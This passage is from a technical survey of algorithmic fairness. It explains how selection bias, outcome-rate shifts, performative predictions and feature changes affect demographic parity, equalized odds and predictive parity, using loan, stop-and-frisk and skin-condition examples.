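Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of the formal argument because they do not accept ignorability for race in any population. A child's race at birth is correlated with the family's education, income and neighborhood. The standard fairness model makes a weaker assumption, that ignorability holds among people with the same confounders. Selection on a mediator can violate even this assumption, as it does in the loan files.

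### A test that can only reject

The same paper derives a test from this condition. Take a group x, the other group x′ and any covariates w that occur in group x. No model with independent noise can have the right counterfactuals if:

P(I = 1 | w, x) > P(I = 1 | x) / P(I = 1 | x′)

If ignorability held in the data, the left side would equal the ratio on the right multiplied by the chance that the same person would have entered the data as a member of x′. That chance is at most 1, so the left side could not exceed the ratio.

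An analyst can calculate the ratio from just the group shares in the data and in the population. Women make up 33% of Adult, a widely used dataset drawn from American census records, but made up 50.9% of the population at the time, which gives a ratio of 0.475. Adult has fixed entry rules, such as positive working hours and earnings above $100. Fawkes and colleagues reason that any woman in the census who meets these rules enters the dataset with probability 1, which is more than 0.475, so no model with independent noise fits. For German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers, the ratio is 0.421. For the law school data, the group shares give 0.789, although the paper's main table prints 0.753.

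The test also rejects independent noise in the loan files. Half of x1 and 70% of x0 enter the sample, so the ratio is 0.71, but an applicant in x1 with a verified record enters with probability 1, which exceeds the ratio. In the repayment example, officers approved half of each group, so the ratio is 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the test cannot reject independence there, even though among borrowers diligence depends strongly on the group, and so passing the test is not evidence that the noise is independent.

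### Which predictors remain valid

Some predictors trained on selected data still give correct probabilities for everyone. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* works out when this happens for the best possible predictor, which outputs the exact probability of a positive outcome given its inputs v. The derivation starts from an identity:

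P(Y | v, I = 1) / P(Y | v) = P(I = 1 | v, Y) / P(I = 1 | v)

If inclusion is independent of the outcome among people with the same inputs, the right side is 1, so the probabilities learned from the selected data are correct for the whole population. The table gives the results for a predictor that uses both the features and the group.

| Inclusion depends on | Are the probabilities correct in each group? | Does a score mean the same outcome rate in each group? |
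|---|---|---|
| Features, group or both | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome only | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Outcome together with features, group or both | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A predictor that ignores the group has the same guarantees if people with the same features have the same outcome rate in both groups. Otherwise, it can be wrong about each group even without selection.

A simulation with two groups and one feature tested part of this. The feature averaged −2 in one group and 0 in the other, and higher values made a positive outcome more likely in the first group but less likely in the second. Predictors were trained on 50,000 selected records and tested on 20,000 from the full population, using three inclusion rules in turn. Under the first rule, the chance of inclusion fell as the feature moved away from zero. Under the second it depended only on the outcome, and under the third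 it depended on the outcome and the group. In each case, the relationship between scores and actual outcome rates agreed with the derivation.

The selection probabilities in the second and third rules show how the errors arise. Under the second rule, people with a positive outcome entered the sample with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.4. This doubles the odds of a positive outcome in the sample at every value of the feature, so the best predictor for the sample gives a person with a true probability of 50% a score of 0.67, whichever group they are in. Under the third rule, people with a negative outcome entered with probability 0.8 in both groups, but those with a positive outcome entered with probability 0.5 in one group and 0.25 in the other. A person with a true probability of 50% therefore scores 0.38 in the first group and 0.24 in the second.

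The repayment example belongs in the table's last row. The loan officers could not know who would repay, but they judged diligence, which affects repayment. In x1, 59% of the people who would repay entered the data, compared with 30% of those who would default. In x0, the figure was 50% for both. If the files recorded diligence and the predictor used it, the example would move to the first row.

### Why more data from the same source does not help

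The borrowers' records in the repayment example fit at least two accounts. In one, the groups are equally likely to repay, and the officers screened x1 more closely. In the other, the officers approved people at random, and members of x1 are more likely to repay. Both accounts predict repayment rates of 0.70 and 0.82 among borrowers, so we could not tell them apart however many borrowers we observed.

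Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, without outside data or further assumptions, an analyst can recover P(y | x) from selected data if and only if the causal diagram implies that inclusion is independent of Y given X. Otherwise, there are always two models that give the same distribution for the selected data but different P(y | x) for the population.

More data can make matters worse by making the wrong answer look certain:

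| Borrowers per group | Estimated disparity with 95% interval | Does the interval contain the true value of zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 ± 0.17 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.12 ± 0.04 | No |
| 100,000 | 0.12 ± 0.004 | No |

Statisticians call this the *big data paradox*. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives it for election polls. If the sampled fraction and the correlation between responding and supporting a candidate stay fixed, the estimate's distance from the truth, in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found the problem in very large surveys and concluded that improving data quality reduces error more efficiently than collecting more data.

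Comparisons between groups are sometimes accurate even when estimates of overall levels are not. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) suggests that surveys with selection bias, used appropriately, may still reveal relative patterns. This is plausible if selection distorts every group in a similar way. In the repayment example, selection distorts only one group, so the comparison is wrong.

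Lenders often try to fill the gap by predicting what rejected applicants would have done. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, derive the resulting error. Let r be the share of a group that the lender rejects, and let ε be the average prediction minus the average true outcome among those people. Then:

Disparity after filling in = true disparity + r1 · ε1 − r0 · ε0

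A model trained on the borrowers predicts that 82% of the rejected applicants in x1 would have repaid, but the true figure is 58%. The error is 0.24 for half of x1 and zero for x0, so the disparity in the filled-in data is 0 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, the same as before.

If the lender assumes nothing about the rejected half of each group, that half's repayment rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the true disparity could be between −0.44 and 0.56.

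### What outside information adds

Bareinboim and colleagues also show how population data can restore the answer. Suppose the selected data include some variables C such that inclusion is independent of Y given C and X, and another source gives the distribution of C in each group of the population. Then:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, I = 1) · P(c | x)

The sum runs over the values c. The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from the outside source. If a later review of the files found a reliable sign of diligence, the repayment rates of 0.9 and 0.5 would come from the data on borrowers, and the diligent share of 0.5 would come from the full list of applicants. The formula would then give 0.70 for both groups. Census figures on age would not help, because age is unrelated to selection in this example.

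Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, applied a related method to New York's stop-and-frisk program, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict which people would have no weapon, then adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the stop records. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and precinct, the estimated rate was still 11% for white people, but rose to 14% for Black, 15% for Black Hispanic and 20% for white Hispanic people.

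These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble other residents in all the remaining features. This is a strong assumption because those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion. Reweighting also requires that, among people with the same recorded features, inclusion in the sample is independent of the outcome.

The direction of the error depends on how the selection worked. Kallus and Zhou show that when past decision-makers screened one group more harshly, a predictor adjusted to be fair on the selected data can still disadvantage that group. In the repayment example, closer screening on an unrecorded trait instead gives x1 scores that are too high. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) similarly finds that whether an algorithm inherits bias depends on the form of the bias and how the algorithm is trained.

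A lender can avoid these assumptions by approving a sample of applicants at random. In the repayment example, 1,000 random loans per group would typically give an estimated disparity within 0.04 of zero, much closer to the truth than the estimate from 100,000 selected borrowers. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such a sample from a real lender. It finds that tests of methods for inferring rejected applicants' outcomes give misleading results when they are run on previously accepted clients. It also notes that reweighting cannot correct for decisions based on facts missing from the model's data, such as a court judgment that leads staff to reject an applicant.

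Random approval still covers only the people who apply. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm with such a reputation for discrimination that women do not apply. Its hiring might look fair relative to its applicants, but its past conduct has affected who applies. If the firm's reputation improved, the women who began to apply could differ from earlier applicants in ways that no sample of those earlier applicants would show.

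## Which group fairness measures survive which changes

When circumstances change, a frozen predictor can still satisfy one group fairness measure, such as equalized odds, but no longer satisfy another, such as demographic parity, because the measures depend on different parts of the joint distribution of features and outcomes within each group. An auditor who knows what kind of change to expect can therefore work out which results will still hold.

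### What each measure requires

V denotes all the features that a predictor uses apart from the group, namely the confounders Z and the mediators W. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions under which a measure has the same value in deployment as in training. It draws on *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021).

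| Measure | What must be the same in both settings | As an independence condition |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(v given x) | V is independent of S given X |
| Equalized odds | P(v given x, y) | V is independent of S given X and Y |
| Classification error at given features | P(y given v, x) | Y is independent of S given V and X |

The condition for demographic parity is equivalent to the weaker condition for a frozen predictor, because P(v | x) = P(w | x, z) P(z | x).

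Predictive parity depends on precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Precision depends on who receives a positive prediction and how often those people have a positive outcome. It stays the same if neither P(v | x) nor P(y | v, x) changes.

The condition for classification error fixes how often the predictor is wrong about people with particular features, but its average accuracy can still change. In the loan example, suppose the scores are exact probabilities of repayment and the lender approves everyone with a verified record. In group x1, the predictor is then wrong about the 30% of applicants with a record who would default and the 40% of those without one who would repay. If the share with a record falls from 50% to 30%, as in the payroll database example, these error rates stay the same, but average accuracy falls from 65% to 63%.

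Some other measures change much more. In x1, the true positive rate falls from 64% to 43% and the false positive rate from 33% to 18%. Precision stays at 70%, but only because every approved applicant in x1 has the same features. If approved applicants had different features, a change in their mix could alter precision too.

A fairness measure can also stay stable at a bad value. Singh and colleagues simulated a model that predicts flu from a person's age group, exposure risk and body temperature. The model is trained at one site and used at others that differ in age mix and in how they take temperatures. A predictor using all three features became less accurate as the sites grew more different. Leaving out temperature kept accuracy stable but led to larger violations of equalized odds between adults and children.

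In the simulation's causal graph, exposure risk meets the condition for equalized odds, so the violation carries over to every site. A correction also carries over. Singh and colleagues trained the predictor without temperature and required it to satisfy equalized odds at the original site, and it stayed accurate and fair at the other sites.

Real changes often break several conditions at once. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new medical imaging device, which could produce different images and be used on a different mix of patients. The effects of single changes are still worth knowing, because two common ones have opposite results.

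### When outcome rates change

In medicine, the outcome often causes the features. If an illness becomes more common in one group but still produces the same symptoms, P(y | x) changes while P(v | x, y) stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) shows how this *outcome-rate shift* affects each measure.

Equalized odds carries over exactly. A frozen predictor gives the same score to the same features, so people with the same group and outcome have the same distribution of scores in both settings. Each group therefore keeps the same true and false positive rates at any cutoff.

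Acceptance rates and precision also depend on p, the share of the group with a positive outcome:

Acceptance rate = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

Precision = p · TPR / [p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR]

Suppose the true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate 0.2 in both groups, and half of each group has a positive outcome. The acceptance rate is then 0.50 and precision is 0.80 in both groups, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. If the outcome rate in one group falls to 0.3, that group's figures become:

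Acceptance rate = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

Precision = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

Equalized odds still holds, but there is now a gap of 12 percentage points in acceptance and 17 in precision.

The acceptance gap can survive a shift in special cases. Because the acceptance rate is linear in p, the gap changes by:

ΔGap = Δp1 · (TPR1 − FPR1) − Δp0 · (TPR0 − FPR0)

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a predictor can satisfy demographic parity both before and after a shift only in two situations. Either TPR equals FPR in both groups, which makes the predictor useless, or the shifts satisfy:

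Δp0 / Δp1 = (TPR1 − FPR1) / (TPR0 − FPR0)

For example, if TPR exceeds FPR by 0.6 in x1 and by 0.3 in x0, a 10-point fall in x1's outcome rate must come with a 20-point fall in x0's.

Changing outcome rates by the same proportion in every group does not always preserve the gap in acceptance rates, although a remark in the same paper gives this looser condition as sufficient. With the error rates above and outcome rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the acceptance rates are 0.56 and 0.44. Halving both outcome rates gives acceptance rates of 0.38 and 0.32, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 6. Lowering both outcome rates by 20 points would have kept the gap at 12.

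For predictive parity, the condition is simplest in terms of odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) · TPR / FPR

A predictor that satisfies predictive parity before the shift still satisfies it afterwards if and only if the odds of a positive outcome change by the same factor in both groups.

In simulations by Asiaee and Aryan, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 whatever the size of the shift, while the demographic parity gap ranged from near zero to over 0.2. The simulated data satisfy the assumption by construction. A test on the Adult dataset also enforces it, by resampling records within each combination of group and outcome. These experiments confirm the algebra, but they can't show how often real changes take this form.

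### Estimating and correcting the shift

Under an outcome-rate shift, an analyst can estimate the new outcome rate before seeing any outcomes. Rearranging the formula for the acceptance rate gives:

p = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the acceptance rate among new applicants is 0.38, p is 0.18 / 0.6, or 0.3. This is the simplest form of *black-box shift estimation*. It works only if P(v | x, y) stays the same. If acceptance fell because the lender had changed how it verifies income, the formula would wrongly indicate a fall in repayment.

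Asiaee and Aryan build a correction method on such estimates:

1. Estimate each group's new outcome rate from records without outcomes.
2. Correct each score by multiplying its odds by the factor by which the odds of the outcome have changed. When the outcome rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3, this factor is 3/7, so a score of 0.8 (odds of 4) becomes 0.63 (odds of about 1.7).
3. Choose a cutoff for each group so that all groups have the same acceptance rate, and pick the acceptance rate with the lowest estimated error.

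The method was tested on simulated groups whose outcome rates were 0.3 and 0.5 in training and swapped in deployment. The equalized odds gap in the table is the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| New cutoffs, uncorrected scores | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
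| Full method | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |

The method nearly eliminates the acceptance gap, but it makes the equalized odds gap five times as large and also widens the precision gap. Correcting the scores hardly matters for demographic parity, because the correction keeps applicants within each group in the same order and the analyst can equalize acceptance rates without knowing any outcomes. The correction mainly helps the analyst estimate the errors better. The method also requires knowing each person's group in deployment, and using separate cutoffs for each group could lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

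### The same fall in outcomes from another cause

A lender cannot know from a fall in the outcome rate alone which fairness measure will still hold. Suppose that in a recession, two in five borrowers who would have repaid lose their jobs and default, whatever is in their files. The outcome rate again falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but the applicants' features do not change.

| | Before | Outcome-rate shift | Recession with the same features |
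|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

If the recession affects only one group, demographic parity still holds but equalized odds fails, which is the reverse of what happens in an outcome-rate shift. The true positive rate stays at 0.80 only because the job losses are equally common among accepted and rejected applicants.

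### When predictions change decisions

Using a predictor can itself cause this kind of change. If a judge detains the defendants whom a model flags, those who would have reoffended can't do so while in custody, so they count as false positives. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) studies such *performative* predictors, whose use affects the outcomes they predict.

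Let D be 1 if the lender grants a loan, and let Y(0) and Y(1) be the outcomes a person would have without and with the loan. Mishler and Dalmasso assume that the features, predictions and both potential outcomes have the same joint distribution before and after deployment, so only the decisions change. Among people who are alike in everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, the outcome rate is:

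P(D = 0) · E[Y(0)] + P(D = 1) · E[Y(1)]

This average moves when the approval rate does. Demographic parity doesn't involve outcomes, so it holds, but precision and both error rates can change.

In one example, a lender decides which applicants get loans, and the outcome is whether an applicant becomes a homeowner. In group 0, 80% of applicants have a high income, compared with 60% in group 1. At first, the lender approves 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income ones. Without a loan, 80% of high-income and 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds of becoming a homeowner by 10, which raises these shares to 97.6% and 81.1%.

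A predictor based only on income gives high-income applicants a positive prediction and low-income applicants a negative one. In the training data, the share of negative predictions that are correct is the same in both groups:

1 − (0.7 × 0.300 + 0.3 × 0.811) = 0.547

Suppose loan officers respond to the predictions by approving more low-income applicants in group 1, so that their approval rate rises from 0.3 to 0.9. In that group, the share becomes:

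1 − (0.1 × 0.300 + 0.9 × 0.811) = 0.240

The share is still 0.547 in group 0, so negative predictions are no longer equally reliable. The predictor's accuracy in group 1 also falls, from 78% to 66%. Both measures get worse because the loans helped the applicants, raising the proportion of low-income people in group 1 who become homeowners from 45% to 76%.

Positive predictions are still correct equally often in both groups, so predictive parity in the narrow sense holds in this example. The 20-point gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions also stays the same.

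Mishler and Dalmasso use a second predictor to show how equalized odds can fail. It gives a positive prediction to 31% of people, chosen at random, so the true and false positive rates are both 31% in each group. If the lender then approves everyone in group 1 with a positive prediction, that group's true positive rate rises to 35% and its false positive rate falls to 14%, while both rates in group 0 stay at 31%.

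Their remedy is to define the outcome under a fixed decision. In the homeownership example, an auditor could ask whether each person would become a homeowner without a loan. By this standard, 70% of negative predictions are correct in each group before and after deployment, however many loans the lender makes.

The paper attributes this stability to the assumption that each person's observed outcome is the potential outcome for the decision they received. But the population must also stay the same, including how people would fare under each decision. If a new subsidy helped people in one group buy homes without a loan, the measure would change.

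It is also harder to measure, because records show the outcome without a loan only for people who did not get one. To estimate that outcome for the others, an analyst generally has to assume that the recorded features include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. For repayment, the natural decision to hold fixed is approval. The missing outcomes are then those of rejected applicants, so the selection problem returns.

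### When people change their features

People may also respond to a predictor by changing the features it uses. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) models people who have a single feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and who are accepted if it reaches a cutoff. People within a distance m below the cutoff try to raise their feature, and those closest to the cutoff are most likely to succeed. On average, half of the people in this range succeed, so the acceptance rate rises by m/2.

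Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 in both groups, so each starts with a 50% acceptance rate. If m is 0.2 in group x0 and 0.1 in x1, perhaps because people in x0 have more money to improve their applications, the acceptance rates become 60% and 55%. Demographic parity fails even though everyone responds to the same cutoff. Equalized odds can also fail, because the features of people with the same outcome have changed.

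Chen and colleagues assume that the changes are real improvements, so P(y | v, x) stays the same. A person who raises their feature is then as likely to have a good outcome as someone who already had the higher value. This assumption would be wrong for an applicant who obtains a verified record by asking an employer for payslips, without becoming any more likely to repay. The error rate at given features can then change as well.

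### Limits on how far a gap can move

The lender may be able to put an upper bound on the new acceptance gap even before it has the new applicants' features. Chen and colleagues derive such bounds from assumptions about how large a change could be.

For demographic parity, let ω(v) be P^dep(v | x) / P^tr(v | x), which measures how much more common the features v become in a group. The group's new acceptance rate is the training average of ω times the decision, so the change in the rate equals the covariance between ω and the decision. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. With two groups, this gives:

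Gap in deployment ≤ gap in training + Σ √[a · (1 − a) · Var(ω)]

The sum is over the groups, and a is the acceptance rate of the given group in training. For a given amount of change in the features, the limit is loosest when a is near 0.5.

In the payroll database example, the share of x1 with a verified record falls from 0.5 to 0.3. This makes ω 0.6 for applicants with a record and 1.4 for those without, so its variance is 0.16. The group therefore adds √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.20 to the limit on the approval gap. The gap was initially 0.20, so the limit is 0.40, and the gap does reach it. But if the share falls by 20 points in both groups, the limit rises to 0.60 while the actual gap stays at 0.20. The formula ignores the direction of each change, so it adds the two changes even though they offset each other.

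Chen and colleagues also apply the limit to their model of people who change their features, but their printed formula for this case omits the square root. With a cutoff of 0.5, m = 0.2 in one group and no response in the other, the printed formula limits the gap to 3 points, but the model produces a gap of 10. With the square root, the limit is 18 points.

For an outcome-rate shift between two groups, the limit is simpler. If B is the most that a group's outcome rate could change, then:

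Gap in deployment ≤ gap in training + Σ B · |TPR − FPR|

In the earlier example, where TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0.2, changes of up to 20 points in each group's outcome rate could open a demographic parity gap of at most 0.24. The gap gets that large only if the two rates move in opposite directions. A more informative predictor has a larger difference between TPR and FPR, so its demographic parity result is more sensitive to changes in outcome rates.

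Chen and colleagues tested both limits on about 1.6 million records from the American Community Survey, a census survey. The predictors estimated whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the groups were men and women. The features shifted much more than the outcome between states, but the outcome shifted more within a state between 2014 and 2018.

In the comparison over time, the limit based on outcome rates was higher than the actual increase in the demographic parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. In the comparison between states, the limit based on features was useful only for some cutoffs. The assumptions held only approximately in both comparisons. When features and outcome rates change together, an analyst can't add the two limits without knowing more about the steps in between.

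### Changing group sizes

A change in group sizes alone, as with the lender's new branches, shifts the overall acceptance rate but leaves the gaps between groups unchanged. Suppose a predictor accepts 80% of group x0 and 40% of group x1. As x1's share of the population rises from 0 to 100%, the overall rate falls in a straight line from 80% to 40%. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) shows that the steepness of this line is the demographic parity gap.

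An ordinary demographic parity constraint keeps the overall acceptance rate from changing with group shares, but does not control what that rate is. Taturyan and colleagues aim to keep the rate near a chosen target as group shares change. Their method trains 30 predictors on data reweighted to have different group shares, then searches for the mixture of predictors with the lowest upper bound on error, subject to a limit on the average squared distance between the acceptance rate and the target.

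The guarantee covers every group share in a chosen range, so the lender need not know which share it will face. For example, suppose the share of x1 varies evenly between 10% and 90%, and the acceptance rate's root mean squared distance from the target is at most 1 percentage point. Apart from estimation error, the acceptance rate is then within 2.7 points of the target throughout the range.

The method was trained on census records from California and applied to 11 other states, with race as the sensitive attribute. It stayed closer to the target than the competing methods in every state. Its acceptance rate still varied somewhat with racial composition, because the states' populations also differ in ways the guarantee does not cover.

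The guarantee does not ensure useful predictions either, since a predictor that accepts everybody with the same probability would meet it perfectly. When Taturyan and colleagues aimed for demographic parity on the Adult dataset, their method lost more accuracy than other methods at low levels of unfairness.

### Why equal performance can mislead

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* argues that equal accuracy or equal error rates do not reliably show that a predictor serves both groups equally well, even when the data represent the population well. If the groups differ in their features or outcomes, the best possible predictor will generally perform better on one group than on the other.

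The loan example shows this when the scores are exact probabilities of repayment and the lender approves everyone with a verified record:

| Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 82% | 44% | 80% | 74% |
| x1 | 64% | 33% | 70% | 65% |

No other rule based on the same features would be more accurate for either group, so the lender could equalize accuracy only by making more mistakes about x0, which would not help x1.

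The fairness measures that the best predictor satisfies depend on how the groups differ. If the predictor uses the group as an input, people with the same score always have the same outcome rate in every group, but its error rates are not guaranteed to be equal across groups under any of the differences the paper considers. A predictor that ignores the group satisfies equalized odds if people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in every group. The condition for equalized odds to survive a change of setting is similar, but it compares settings instead of groups.

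The paper recommends adding a *controlled evaluation*, which reweights the data so that the people being compared have the same mix of features. If x0 had the same share of applicants with verified records as x1, its accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. So 4 points of the 9-point difference in accuracy come from the groups having different shares of applicants with a record. The other 5 arise because applicants with a record repay more often in x0 than in x1.

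In an experiment with census data, controlling for features explained more of the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups when the task was predicting income than when it was predicting public health insurance.

An evaluation that controls for features can fail to reveal a bad predictor. If people with the same features have the same outcome rate in every group, then any predictor that ignores group, however poor, has the same error rate for those people in every group. Controlling for features would then remove the difference in performance without showing that a better predictor could have helped one group much more.

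### Group measures and counterfactual fairness

In some settings, a group measure can stand in for counterfactual fairness, which nobody can observe directly. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, assume that neither the group nor the outcome affects the other, that the group shares no causes with the other variables, and that causal effects do not happen to cancel out. They then match three sources of bias to three measures:

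- If the group affects how outcomes are recorded but not the true outcomes, as when police are more likely to record crimes by members of one group, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity.
- If entry into the data depends on the outcome and the group, it is equivalent to equalized odds.
- If entry depends on the features and the group, it is equivalent to calibration, meaning that a prediction implies the same outcome rate in every group.

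A counterfactually fair predictor can fail other fairness measures in the training data and pass them in deployment. For example, group and outcome may not be associated in the full population, but become associated in the training data because entry into those data depends on both. A useful predictor will then generally fail demographic parity in the training data, even if it is counterfactually fair. If it is counterfactually fair, the same predictor will satisfy demographic parity when deployed on the full population.

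### Measures and changes compared

The table summarizes how four kinds of change affect the fairness measures of a frozen predictor. "Holds" means the measure has the same value in deployment as in training, apart from sampling error. The causal effects are group averages and rely on the standard fairness model.

Real improvements in people's features belong in the second column, and feedback through decisions belongs in the last. Selection that depends only on the outcome and the group belongs in the third column, because it leaves P(v | x, y) unchanged. If several changes happen together, a measure that holds under each of them still holds.

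| Measure | Only group sizes change | Features change, but not outcome rates at given features | Outcome rates change, but not features at given outcomes | Outcomes change, but not features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and total disparity in predictions | Holds | Can change | Can change | Holds |
| Equalized odds | Holds | Can change | Holds | Can change |
| Predictive parity | Holds | Can change | Can change | Can change |
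| Error at given features, within each group | Holds | Holds | Can change | Can change |
| Average accuracy within each group | Holds | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Equalized odds for outcomes under a fixed decision | Holds | Can change | Can change | Holds if only decisions have changed |
| Direct effect on the prediction | Holds | Can change if the features of x0 do | Can change if the features of x0 do | Holds |
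| Indirect and spurious effects on the prediction | Holds | Can change | Can change | Holds |
| Causal effects on the true outcome | Holds | Can change | Can change | Can change |

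## Testing whether mechanisms match and choosing a remedy

An analyst with some deployment data can test which mechanisms have changed. A lender with a frozen predictor can measure the new gap in scores without such a test, by scoring the new applicants and comparing the group averages. But this doesn't show why the gap changed. If applicants now do different kinds of work, the lender needs a different remedy than if its payroll database has stopped finding their records.

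### A test for each mechanism

Schrouff and colleagues give a procedure that needs a causal diagram, the training data and a small sample from deployment:

1. Draw the diagram and choose a variable to test.
2. If the variable has no causes in the diagram, compare its distribution in the two settings directly.
3. Otherwise, use part of the data to train a classifier that predicts a record's setting from the variable's direct causes.
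4. Use the classifier to weight the remaining records, so that the direct causes have the same distribution in both settings.
5. Compare the variable's weighted average in the two settings with a t-test, and repeat this on resampled data to make the result more stable.
6. If the averages differ significantly, add an arrow from the setting indicator S to the variable.

Each record's weight is proportional to 1 / P(causes | S), so records with causes that are rare in their own setting count for more.

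In the loan example, suppose half of the training applicants belong to group x1, but 80% of the new applicants do. If each group's share of verified records stays the same, the overall share falls from 60% to 54%. The weights make each group count for half in both settings, so the weighted share is 60% in both. The fall therefore came from the group sizes, and the mechanism for W has not changed. If the payroll database had lowered the share in x1 to 30%, the weighted share in deployment would be 50%, and a large enough sample would show the change.

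Comparing averages can hide changes that matter for fairness. If the share fell from 70% to 60% in x0 and rose from 50% to 60% in x1, the weighted average would still be 60%, even though the gap in approvals would have disappeared. The lender should therefore test W separately within each group.

An image has too many dimensions to test one by one. Schrouff and colleagues instead train a model to predict the outcome from the image and test the model's output. This test can't detect changes in the image that leave the output the same.

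### False alarms and missed changes

At the usual 5% level, one test in 20 gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. With 27 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 75%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result must reach the 0.19% level, which makes real changes harder to detect.

To check their procedure, Schrouff and colleagues compared random samples from the same dermatology data. The false alarm rate for individual variables ranged from 2% to 8.5% and was less stable when they had fewer records for estimating the weights. They then removed some younger acne patients from one sample. The tests correctly found a change in age and in the frequency of acne, and no change in the images.

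A test on a small sample can easily miss a change. With 100 applicants from x1 in each setting, a test would detect the payroll database's 20-point drop about 84% of the time, but a 5-point drop only 11% of the time. To detect the smaller drop 80% of the time, the lender would need about 1,560 applicants from x1 in each setting.

A passed test is therefore weak evidence that mechanisms match, and a confidence interval is more informative. If 50 of the 100 applicants in each setting have a record, the 95% interval for the change in that share runs from −14 to +14 percentage points. Since a record adds 0.3 to a score in x1, the group's average score could have moved by up to 0.04 in either direction, about a third of the 0.13 gap.

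Another check by Schrouff and colleagues shows that the tests can miss a large change. They randomly shuffled the diagnosis labels within each case, and the tests found a change in the frequency of 19 of the 27 conditions but none in the images that go with each label. Those images had changed, because after the shuffle a case labeled as acne could show any condition. Schrouff and colleagues count the result as correct because they had not altered the images themselves.

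The diagram can also be wrong. If it leaves out a cause of W, such as the applicant's occupation, a change in that cause will look like a change in the mechanism for W. Schrouff and colleagues advise using the tests to find potential problems, not to establish that a feature is stable.

Sample size also affects how gaps compare across groups. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, audited synthetic clinical data for 15 social characteristics. The raw equalized odds gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of significant results. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they scaled each gap by the smallest gap the sample could detect.

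### Skin conditions in four countries

Schrouff and colleagues applied the tests to a model that identifies skin conditions from one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. It chooses among 26 common conditions and an "other" category. They trained it on 12,024 adult cases from an American teledermatology service, then tested it on 1,924 further cases from that service and 1,843 from Colombia. They also used 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows how often the correct condition was among the model's top three guesses.

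| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the American data and 12.86 in the Colombian data. An auditor who saw only the American results could reasonably have called the model fair.

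In the tests, every part of the diagram differed between the United States and Colombia. The Colombian patients were older. Among people of the same age and sex, three of the 27 condition categories differed significantly in frequency between the two countries. The images also differed between the countries for people of the same age and sex with the same diagnosis. For example, older women with one common type of benign growth had a median of three photographs per case in the United States and five in Colombia, although the Colombian figure comes from only 18 cases.

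A different mix of conditions can't explain all the changes in the gaps. In the Australian and New Zealand data, accuracy for that same growth rose with age, while overall accuracy fell. The gap between age groups for this growth was almost 32 points in those data, compared with 4 points in the American data.

Some gaps barely changed between countries. The largest difference between skin types was 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia. However, this comparison is imprecise because only 53 of the American test cases came from people with the two darkest skin types.

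### General and cardiac intensive care

In the second study, Schrouff and colleagues used records from one Boston hospital to build a model that predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on data from general units (17,641 patients) and applied it to two cardiac units (10,442 patients).

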